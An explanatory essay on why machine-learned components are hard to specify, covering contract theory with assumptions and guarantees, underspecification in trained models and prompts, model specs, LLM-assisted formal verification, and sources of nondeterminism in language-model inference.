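# Specifying machine-learned components: why input-output guarantees are hard to state and what could replace them

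## What a specification does in a system made of components

Engineers build large systems out of components, parts that each do one job and that people can design, test and replace separately. A car has an engine and brakes, and an operating system has a scheduler and a file system. Different teams or companies often build these parts, and they can work apart because they have specifications, statements that separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue that the growth of the older engineering disciplines depended on such statements. They contrast modern cars with the Ford Model K, an early car that workers fitted largely by hand, so a door from one would not fit another without adjustment.

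Many components now get their behaviour from models trained on data. A learned component consists of such a model and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. In a car's image classifier, for example, code rescales the camera picture, the model computes a score for each possible label, and more code picks the label with the highest score. A language model that answers customers is another example.

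Learned components usually have an interface, which defines the form of their inputs and outputs. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a label, but its interface doesn't guarantee that the label is right. Several providers of language models offer "structured outputs", which force a model's answer into a format the developer has chosen. Stoica and colleagues point out that such formats typically describe the syntax of an answer and not its semantics. A program that receives a well-formed refund decision therefore has no assurance that the customer was owed a refund.

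### A tax return in three functions

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses a deliberately boring example of software without machine learning, a program that computes taxes with three functions. The first computes a customer's adjusted gross income, which is total income after certain adjustments that the tax code allows. The second computes deductions, some of which depend on the customer's income bracket. The third uses these two numbers to write the text of the tax return.

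The income function's interface specifies only that the output is a whole number. For the deductions function, that number means an income in dollars for one tax year, calculated by the rules of the tax code, and the function relies on all of this when it picks a bracket. Interaction semantics is a precise account of what one component's output means to the components that receive it, and what they may rely on. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, a channel only reproduces at one end a distinction that existed at the other. Reich (2020), in *A theory of interaction semantics*, argues that meaning cannot be transmitted this way. It comes from what the receiver does with the signal, and two signals mean the same if processing them leads to equivalent states of the world. On this view, one has to look at the function that uses "55,000" to know what the number means.

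The tax code determines what each function should compute, so developers can judge any single output. For a valid input, the return is either correct or wrong. Kästner and colleagues stress that nobody would call it "95% accurate", and that a program with correct returns for 98% of its users would have a bug. Judging an output requires a way to check it as well as a description of the task. Stoica and colleagues distinguish the two but note that they sometimes coincide. For example, "solve x³ − x = 0" describes a task, and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. For a radio, the circuit diagram describes the device, while a technician checks it against the expected voltages at various points. When a rule can check the outputs, the system can act without supervision because no person has to look at each one.

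A specification also helps developers identify which component caused an error. Suppose the tax code let customers deduct medical expenses above a tenth of adjusted gross income. A customer has 8,000 dollars of such expenses and a true adjusted gross income of 55,000, so the right deduction is 2,500. A bug makes the income function return 65,000, so the deductions function computes 1,500, and that figure appears on the return. The deductions function is still correct, because 1,500 is the right deduction for an income of 65,000. A developer who checks whether each function met its specification for the input it received will clear the deductions and report functions and find the fault in the income function.

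The developer can then repair or replace the faulty part without touching the rest. The team could even buy a new income function from another company and leave the other two functions as they were, as long as the new one satisfied the same specification. Kästner and colleagues hold that correcting one component should never make the system less correct. A repair could still make this customer's return worse if the deductions function had a second bug that happened to cancel the first. But the second bug was there before the repair, and with a specification the developer can find it instead of undoing the repair.

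Finally, developers can reason about the whole program without looking inside its parts. If every function gives the correct output for its input, the return is correct. Someone working on the report function needs to know the specifications of the other two, but not their code. Programmers build libraries on top of other libraries in this way, mostly without reading the code of the ones they use.

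### Contracts

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) gives a short written specification for a function that computes deductions from adjusted gross income and expenses according to a named part of the US tax code. The specification requires the income to be positive. This is a precondition, which the caller must satisfy before the function runs. If the precondition holds, the function must return the deduction, and this requirement is called a postcondition. People with large business losses can have a negative adjusted gross income, so either the income function must rule that out or somebody has to handle the case before the call.

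A component's contract specifies what the component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees when that assumption holds. Hardware datasheets have the same structure, listing conditions such as a temperature range and an input voltage, and then the performance a buyer can expect under those conditions. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) recounts that the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer called this way of specifying components "design by contract" and supported its use for software libraries. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) then built a general mathematical model of contracts for system design, which covers both functional and non-functional aspects of a component.

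Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, which presents a software tool for calculating with contracts, give the standard definitions. A behaviour assigns a value to every variable of the system, or a whole history of values where time matters. A component M is the set of behaviours that an observer could witness from it. A property P is also a set, containing the behaviours that meet some criterion. M satisfies P when M ⊆ P, so that the component can do nothing outside the property. A contract is a pair of properties C = (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. M implements the contract when

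M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E ⊆ A.

E is the rest of the system. Joining two components leaves only the behaviours possible for both, which is why their sets are intersected. The condition is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. This means that whatever the component does, either the guarantee holds or the rest of the system has broken the assumption.

A contract can therefore have three outcomes in a single run of a system. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use contracts to trace faults in machines such as self-driving cars. They call a contract active when its assumption and guarantee both hold, failed when the assumption holds but the guarantee does not, and idle when the assumption does not hold. Only a failed contract is evidence of a fault in the component. In the tax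 program, the income function's contract failed, while the deductions function's contract was active because the function received a positive income and returned the correct deduction for it.

Safe replacement now has an exact condition, which the theory calls refinement. A contract C = (A, G) refines C′ = (A′, G′), written C ≤ C′, when

A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′.

The new contract C refines the old contract C′ if its assumption is the same or weaker, so that it accepts every environment C′ accepted, and its guarantee is at least as strong wherever the old assumption holds. Any component that implements C will then satisfy a buyer who asked for C′. The direction of the assumption is easy to get backwards. For example, a new deductions function that handles more kinds of expense but works only for incomes above 10,000 dollars does not refine the old contract, because the old contract also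 covered customers who earn less.

Composition means joining components so that the output of one becomes the input of another, and deriving what the whole guarantees. The formula is shortest if each guarantee already has the form G ∪ ¬A, which the literature calls saturated. For two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the definition in Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, gives the joint contract (A, G) with

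G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The joint guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The joint assumption also allows behaviours in which one of the components breaks its contract, but this is harmless because components that implement their contracts never produce those behaviours. The outside world therefore only has to ensure that the components' assumptions, A₁ and A₂, hold when both components keep their contracts. If the first component's guarantee already ensures A₂, it discharges that assumption, and the outside world does not have to ensure it separately.

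A small example from Graebener and colleagues, with one variable renamed, has two components in a row. The first turns a number i into a number o, and the second turns o into p.

| | Input | Output | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | i | o | 0 ≤ i ≤ 2 | o + i ≤ 3 |
| Second component | o | p | o ≤ 5 | o + 2p ≥ 6 |
| The two joined | i | p | 0 ≤ i ≤ 2 | 2p ≥ i + 3 |

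The second component assumes that its input o is at most 5. The first component guarantees o ≤ 3 − i, and i is at least 0, so o is at most 3 and the assumption always holds. The joint contract can therefore omit it, and nobody outside the system has to check it. Substituting the largest o that the first guarantee permits into the second gives the joint guarantee: 2p ≥ 6 − o ≥ 6 − (3 − i) = i + 3. If i is 1, p is at least 2, whatever value o takes.

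If the first guarantee were weakened to o + i ≤ 6, an input of 0 could produce o = 6 and break the second assumption. The joint contract would then need the narrower assumption 1 ≤ i ≤ 2, and whoever supplies i would have to meet it.

The practical gain comes when the joint contract refines the contract that the customer wanted for the whole system. As Incer and colleagues explain, engineers can then hand the component contracts to separate suppliers and know in advance that the delivered parts will together meet the overall requirement. (A related operation, the quotient, computes the contract for a part that is still missing.)

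In the example, the dependence runs one way, from the first component to the second. Circular dependence is harder to handle. If two components each make assumptions about the other, both can break their guarantees without violating either contract, because each failure breaks the assumption on which the other guarantee depends. The algorithm of Incer and colleagues does not allow two components to be composed when each drives an input that the other makes assumptions about. For contracts between groups of interacting agents, Kanno and colleagues proved that the local contracts guarantee the overall requirement if and only if each agent's required behaviour satisfies its neighbours' assumptions about it and no chain of these assumptions forms a loop.

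An assumption can do as much damage as a loop if nobody passes it on to the designers of the other components. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, describe a warehouse robot whose perception software locates people to within a stated error, but only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. A designer told only to steer the robot to its dock may well deliver a controller that turns too fast. The controller then does its own task and the perception software breaks no guarantee, because its guarantee assumed slower turns, but the robot misjudges where a worker is standing.

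### Specifications on demand

Kästner and colleagues admit that strong formal specifications like these, familiar from computer-science textbooks, almost never appear in practice. Most specifications are informal text, such as library documentation. Many cover only part of the behaviour and leave out side effects or the use of memory and time, and some components have no written specification at all. Conventional components also interact in unforeseen ways. Learned components are therefore not the only ones that lack full specifications. Kästner also points out that software engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts.

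Engineers can usually write a specification for ordinary software when they need one. If two developers disagree about whether 2,500 dollars is the right deduction, they can open the tax code, work out the case in front of them and write down the rule. They can then assign blame or renegotiate what the function should do for its users. Kästner and colleagues say that this is possible "in principle", and no team does it for every case. It mostly works, though, because a programmer wrote the function to carry out some rule, which the developers can recover.

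A learned component may have no such rule. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines Rasa, an open-source dialogue system. One component in Rasa labels each message with the user's likely intent, and another chooses the next action from the state of the conversation, which includes that label. The first component clearly outputs a list of intents in order of confidence, but it is much less clear what the second may rely on, since a high score for "request" does not guarantee that the user requested anything. Cao and colleagues write that the outputs of learned components "for specific inputs are not guaranteed", which makes it "more difficult to formulate interaction semantics" than in traditional systems. They attribute this to the stochastic nature of the models and cite the magazine version of Kästner, Kang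 and Apel's *Feature Interactions on Steroids* in support. That article's argument, however, is based on missing specifications, not randomness, and a component can have either problem without the other.

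## Tasks with no rule for the right output

Engineers often train a model because nobody can write down the rule that the component should follow. A programmer can look up how to compute a tax deduction, but no text lists which arrangements of pixels show a cat. So engineers collect examples, such as pictures that people have labelled, and run a program that searches for a function whose outputs match the labels well. Kästner and colleagues argue that the lack of a specification is the reason to use machine learning for such tasks.

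Learning from examples changes what it means for a component to be good. With the tax program, the claim is that the output f(x) is correct for every valid input x. With a learned component, engineers usually estimate an average instead:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input drawn at random from some distribution P, Y is the label that came with it, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the output and the label. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the error rate. R(f) depends on P, so a classifier with a 5% error rate on daytime photographs may do much worse at night. Whether a rate is good depends on the problem. Kästner and colleagues remark that people would be quite happy with 30% correct answers on some hard problems, while on others 99% is okay but not great.

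An average like this fits badly into a contract. In the standard theory, a guarantee either allows a behaviour or rules it out, whereas an error rate describes a whole distribution of inputs. One mislabelled picture doesn't show that the classifier broke its contract, because a 5% error rate allows some wrong labels. But the component that receives the labels has to act on each one individually.

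Kästner and colleagues point out that people may sometimes disagree about whether even a single output is correct. Suppose a component marks online comments as insulting or not, and for each of a hundred borderline comments, 60% of judges would say "insulting". A component that always answers "insulting" scores 100% if the labels come from a majority vote among many judges, but about 60% if one randomly chosen judge labels each comment. More careful testing won't reveal which score is the true one. The developers can adopt the majority vote as their rule, which makes every output either right or wrong. But when the component answers "insulting", other components may then assume only that most judges would have called the comment insulting.

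### Describing a task and checking the result

Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement specification, which describes a task, from a solution specification, which lets someone check the output. The equation x³ − x = 0 serves as both, but many requests lack at least one.

| Request | Is it clear what to do? | Can the user check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve x³ − x = 0 | Yes | Yes, by substitution |
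| What is the longest river in the world? | Yes | Not from the request alone |
| Write a Java program that counts the word "The" in a file | Only if the user adds whether capitals matter | Yes, if the user supplies test files with known counts |
| How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris? | Only if the user adds which Venice, which Paris and how to travel | Not from the request alone |
| Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style | No | No |

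The travel question could be about Italy and France, or about Venice in California and Paris in Texas. A user can clarify which with a few words. Stoica and colleagues consider the request for a poem inherently ambiguous, since the user may not know what a good poem looks like before seeing it.

Whether anyone can check an output depends on what the receiver knows. Stoica and colleagues assume an average user, who might believe that the Mississippi is the longest river. A program with a table of river lengths would reject that answer. In other tasks, a person can check the output at a glance but a conventional program can't. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, mention the puzzles in which a website visitor picks the tiles that contain a traffic light, and count this among the tasks that a designer can describe precisely. But the description includes no rule about pixels,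 so a conventional program can't use it to check the chosen tiles. Systems that depend on a component for such a task either have a person check its outputs or act on unchecked outputs.

Stoica and colleagues suggest several ways to repair an unclear request. A language model could write several programs for counting "The" in a file, run them all on the same file and show the user where the counts differ. It could also state its assumptions in the answer, such as that the journey is a flight from Italy to France. Different answers don't always mean the request was unclear, since two driving routes can be equally fast. These methods mostly help describe the task. A user who has specified a drive from California to Texas still has to check whether the stated travel time is right.

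### Equal scores, different behaviour

Engineers usually check a trained model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. Such a contract is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over a stated distribution of inputs.

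Many different models can satisfy the same marginal guarantee. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about equally good held-out scores. They compare it to a system of equations that has many solutions because it has more unknowns than equations. The model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the model's random starting values.

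In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting values. On ordinary test pictures, the models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

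The models also differed on ordinary pictures. On average, two models gave different labels to 16% of the test set and to 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings. An engineer who replaced one of these models with another would see almost the same score on the test set but a different label on about one picture in six. The replacement would meet the marginal guarantee, but a downstream component that depended on particular labels could stop working.

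ResNet-50 is now an old design, and better models reduce some of the damage. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger classifier trained on much more data, which reached 86.2% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 55.5% on pixelated ones. Its average accuracy was much higher than ResNet-50's, but its accuracy on pictures with altered contrast varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8. How well the model handled altered contrast still depended on chance during training.

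D'Amour and colleagues also tested a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the familiar cameras differed markedly in reliability on the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the researchers checked that the small sample didn't easily explain the larger variation. A clinic with that camera could not have used the standard test scores to choose between the versions.

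Underspecification is different from a better-known problem, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the labels, so retraining on the same data would tend to produce the same fault. In an underspecified process, by contrast, some of the top-scoring models may behave as the engineers want. D'Amour and colleagues recommend that engineers state the further requirements explicitly and test for them, and they found signs that this need not lower the ordinary score. Engineers who do this are writing more of the specification, and they can include only the requirements they have thought of, such as working with an unfamiliar camera.

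### The prompt as a specification

Developers who build on a language model often do no training themselves. They write a prompt, instructions in ordinary language that the model receives with each input. The prompt is a statement specification, but it is also part of the component, because rewording it can change the outputs. Prompts usually leave a lot out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites research that identifies such gaps as common in human language.

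*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of underspecification to prompts. In one example, a developer's prompt for a travel adviser covers tone and asking for the customer's interests, but not visas. Some answers will mention that the traveller needs a visa and others won't, and both comply with the prompt.

To measure how often this matters, the experimenters collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from existing prompts, a language model's suggestions and an analysis of errors. A requirement could stay on the list if at least one of three people marked it as important. The experimenters built prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, and used scripts and language models to check whether the outputs met all 20. On a sample, the language-model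 checks agreed with human judgments 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and lowest, at 22.9%, for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warnings about the weather. These conditional requirements are also the ones a developer is most likely to overlook when trying out a few examples.

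A model that meets a requirement by default can stop meeting it in the next version. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3. Across these updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for either property, product descriptions and other outputs were 48% less likely to be easy to skim after one minor GPT-4o update, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. The prompt required neither, so the provider broke no contract, but a program that extracted the support contact from each description would have failed more often after the update.

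Stating every requirement in the prompt worked poorly in these experiments. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but when a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o followed them 85.0% of the time on average, so a typical answer missed about three. Some requirements conflicted, but models also followed others less often without any obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues improved results by an average of 4.8% using programs that search for a good wording or a good selection of requirements. These programs need the full list of requirements and an automatic check for each one, so someone must first work out what the component should do.

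All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. But the problem with updates may remain, because a more capable model can still have different defaults.

### Judgment where instructions run out

Companies that train language models have to decide how much to spell out for all their users at once. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework", although it is written in ordinary language, not the mathematical notation of formal specifications.

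In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision removes much of the detailed style guidance. It keeps firm safety boundaries and an order of priority for conflicting instructions, and adds guidance on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

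Yang and colleagues' experiments lend this approach some support. Long lists of rules had drawbacks, and the lists that developers write tend to miss conditional requirements. A model that understood why travellers ask for advice might mention the visa without being told to. However, someone designing the surrounding system can't use "care" to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones as they could use a tax rule, because two reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer showed enough care.

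Examples could clarify a vague specification, as court rulings do for a vague law. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The Model Spec also describes intended behavior, which the models don't always match. The German news site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Developers therefore can't treat the document's contents as guarantees, even where the wording is clear.

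### When proofs are cheap

Many valuable tasks have answers that a machine can check, and the outlook for these is much better. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when it attempts a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines, but the theorem can be stated in one: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2.

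Nobody had to specify which lines Claude should write. The model and the checker together form a component that takes a formal statement and returns either a valid proof, which is safe to use, or nothing. This contract holds for every output, so it avoids the problem with averages.

The same method works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points to these libraries. They show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a mathematical model of the processor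 and operating system.

Developers had already written fuzz tests for the libraries, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and report any crash. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications to be proved. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and while producing them Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

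This greatly strengthens the evidence, since a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. But the requirement was modest. "Does not crash" means much the same for every library, and one can demand it without knowing what the library is for. An image library could satisfy it and still return the wrong picture. OpenNET also reports a proof of a stronger requirement. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, conforms to RFC 1950, a standard for the compressed format that had been published long before.

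Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay based on a late 2024 talk, anticipated this pattern. Galois does formal verification for clients, and the essay predicts that if proofs become cheap, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel (the small core of an operating system), then get stuck. Compilers have fairly clean specifications, so verifying one is "merely expensive", but nobody knows what the formal statement would be for a web browser or a word processor.

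The essay's main evidence is the PDF document format, which has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois couldn't classify most of the files as clearly good or clearly bad. The company spent several years writing a formal specification, which matches neither what existing readers do nor what its authors think readers should do. The essay is more pessimistic about ordinary software than Kästner and colleagues, who hold that developers can in principle provide a specification on demand.

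Proofs that take little effort to produce are therefore enough where a rule for the right output already exists or a generic rule will do. Engineers train a model to recognize pedestrians because they have no such rule, and a formal statement of the right output would require one. Many business tasks fall between these cases. An airline could turn its refund policy into precise rules and have a program check a chatbot's decisions against them. Stoica and colleagues recommend this kind of check after a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misstated the refund policy and the airline had to honour what the chatbot had told the customer.

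Most of the work is then in writing the rules. Language models can help draft them and find cases that the draft leaves open, but somebody has to decide those cases. Galois says that when its engineers ask clients whether a specification should allow a particular behaviour, the typical client doesn't know and hasn't thought about that situation.

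## What it means for a learned component to be stochastic

Besides citing the missing rule, people often say that learned components lack specifications because they are stochastic, meaning that chance affects what they do. Cao and colleagues gave this reason for Rasa, the dialogue system. Yet Rasa seems fairly predictable once training is over. Some of its own tests require a model to give the same output for the same input after being saved and reloaded. Cao and colleagues also planted faults in the code and ran the relevant tests three times on each faulty copy, and the verdicts never changed between runs. Later in the paper, they call machine learning stochastic again, out of concern that training the same program twice can produce different models.

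Chance, or something that looks like it, can enter in at least five places.

| What varies | Who controls it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which output a program draws from the model's probabilities | The developer, if the provider offers the settings | Always taking the likeliest option, or reusing the random seed |
| Rounding in the arithmetic | Whoever runs the server | Software that always adds numbers in the same order |
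| Which model comes out of training | Whoever trains it | Freezing the model, or repeating the training exactly |
| Which version of the model answers | The provider, or a developer who has a copy of the model | Keeping the old version running |
| Which inputs arrive | Mostly nobody | Nothing, though engineers can limit where the system operates |

### Sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

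pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1 and a temperature of 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of passing the case to a human, a 14.2% chance of asking a question and a 1.9% chance of denying the request. At a temperature of 2, the chance of a denial rises to 7.9%.

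The first random step comes when a program draws a number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick a token. That number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. A developer can remove the variation by reusing the seed or by always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of 0).

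*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) distinguishes two ways to describe this process. In the literal description, the model and its random number generator together form a deterministic machine. In the idealized description, each token is a true random draw from the model's probabilities. The idealized description is usually more useful to whoever builds the receiving component, because they don't know the seed.

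Many learned components don't sample. An image classifier that returns the highest-scoring label makes no random draw, but it still has no specification.

### Identical calls, different arithmetic

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it should give the same one every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0.

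The differences start with rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order of additions therefore matters, and the main cause of the differences is how busy the server is. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip divides up its sums. A common theory was that the differences arose because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, had believed this too, but quotes the post's reply that a typical run of a language model contains hardly any operations of that kind.

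*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers to add. If the row is alone in its batch, the chip splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor has enough work to take whole rows, so one of them computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits, and the user who sent the first row cannot tell which calculation the chip did.

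Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers diverged from that point. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In the worst case, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. On 500 other mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. These runs used a 16-bit number format, and switching to 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

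He and colleagues remedy this by making the chip add in the same order whatever the batch size. This slows the chip, because it can no longer divide each batch in the fastest way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the original version and 34.35% on average for the one in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown by filling up batches to a fixed size, so that the chip always divides them in the same way. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) does the extra work only for requests that need a repeatable answer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that exact reproducibility is a "tractable engineering problem" and not a fundamental limit.

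The deterministic modes available today don't always make a model compute identical scores for the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared scores bit by bit under different conditions, using four deterministic set-ups of SGLang and vLLM, two programs that run language models. When running Llama 3.1 8B, three of the set-ups produced matching scores in every comparison, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test when running Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. Qin and colleagues then built their own program, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that server conditions don't affect the scores, and its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

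Repeatable output is easy to promise in a contract. Zhao and colleagues assume the same model, seed, sampling settings, hardware and software, and guarantee the same tokens regardless of which other requests the server is processing. But a customer who calls a model over the internet usually can't check those assumptions. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers let customers set a seed but call the resulting determinism "best-effort" because they may change their servers.

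### Training twice

Training involves random choices, which made D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers behave differently. Once engineers freeze a model for use, those choices are as fixed as a programmer's choice of algorithm. Randomness in training matters again only if someone trains a replacement.

Engineers can make training repeatable too. LMSYS and the developers of the training framework slime trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and got identical training curves. Repeatability helps researchers reproduce an experiment, but it does little for someone writing a contract, because the requirements usually give no reason to prefer one seed to another.

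### When the provider changes the model

When a provider deliberately changes a model's version, the same prompt may start to give different results. A developer who uses the model can mistake this change for chance.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measures how changing the model affects a component that grades search results. The component receives a query and a passage and returns a grade from 0 to 3 for how relevant the passage is. The researchers used two public collections, from 2019 and 2020, in which people had already graded pairs of queries and passages. They kept the prompts fixed, set the temperature to 0 and changed only the model, testing successive versions from six product lines. With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model gives a grade directly. With the other, EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a list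 of questions, and the grade is based on those ratings.

Yu and colleagues count a regression when the older version gave the same grade as the human and the newer one doesn't. For UMBRELA, they report these upgrades:

| Product line | Upgrade | Agreement with human grades, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 | Regressions, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Mini | GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |
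| Qwen | 2.5 to 3 | 58.1% → 42.8% | 59.5% → 48.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama | 3 to 3.1 | 23.0% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 3.1 to 3.5 | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5 to 3.5 | 42.7% → 47.6% | 44.2% → 53.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Flash | 3.7 to 3.8 | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |

The regression rates make sense only as shares of all pairs. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the pairs that GPT-4o mini graded correctly, but getting 28% of those wrong would lower agreement by at most about 16 points, and agreement fell by more than 20. So GPT-5 mini misgraded nearly half of the pairs that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly. Llama 3.1 agreed with people much more often than Llama 3 did, but it still misgraded over a quarter of the pairs that Llama 3 had graded correctly.

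The prompt also made a difference. With EXAM, upgrading to GPT-5 mini raised agreement in both years, and regressions were 11.5%. But for the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, EXAM increased regressions from 4.8% to 11.5%. A developer can't tell from a model's general reputation how an upgrade will affect a particular component.

Some of these changes could come from the arithmetic noise described above. To check, Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash version three times on the 2019 collection, and total agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. Individual grades may still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out. Noise might therefore explain part of the 2.3% for the last Gemini upgrade, but it seems unlikely to explain the 28%.

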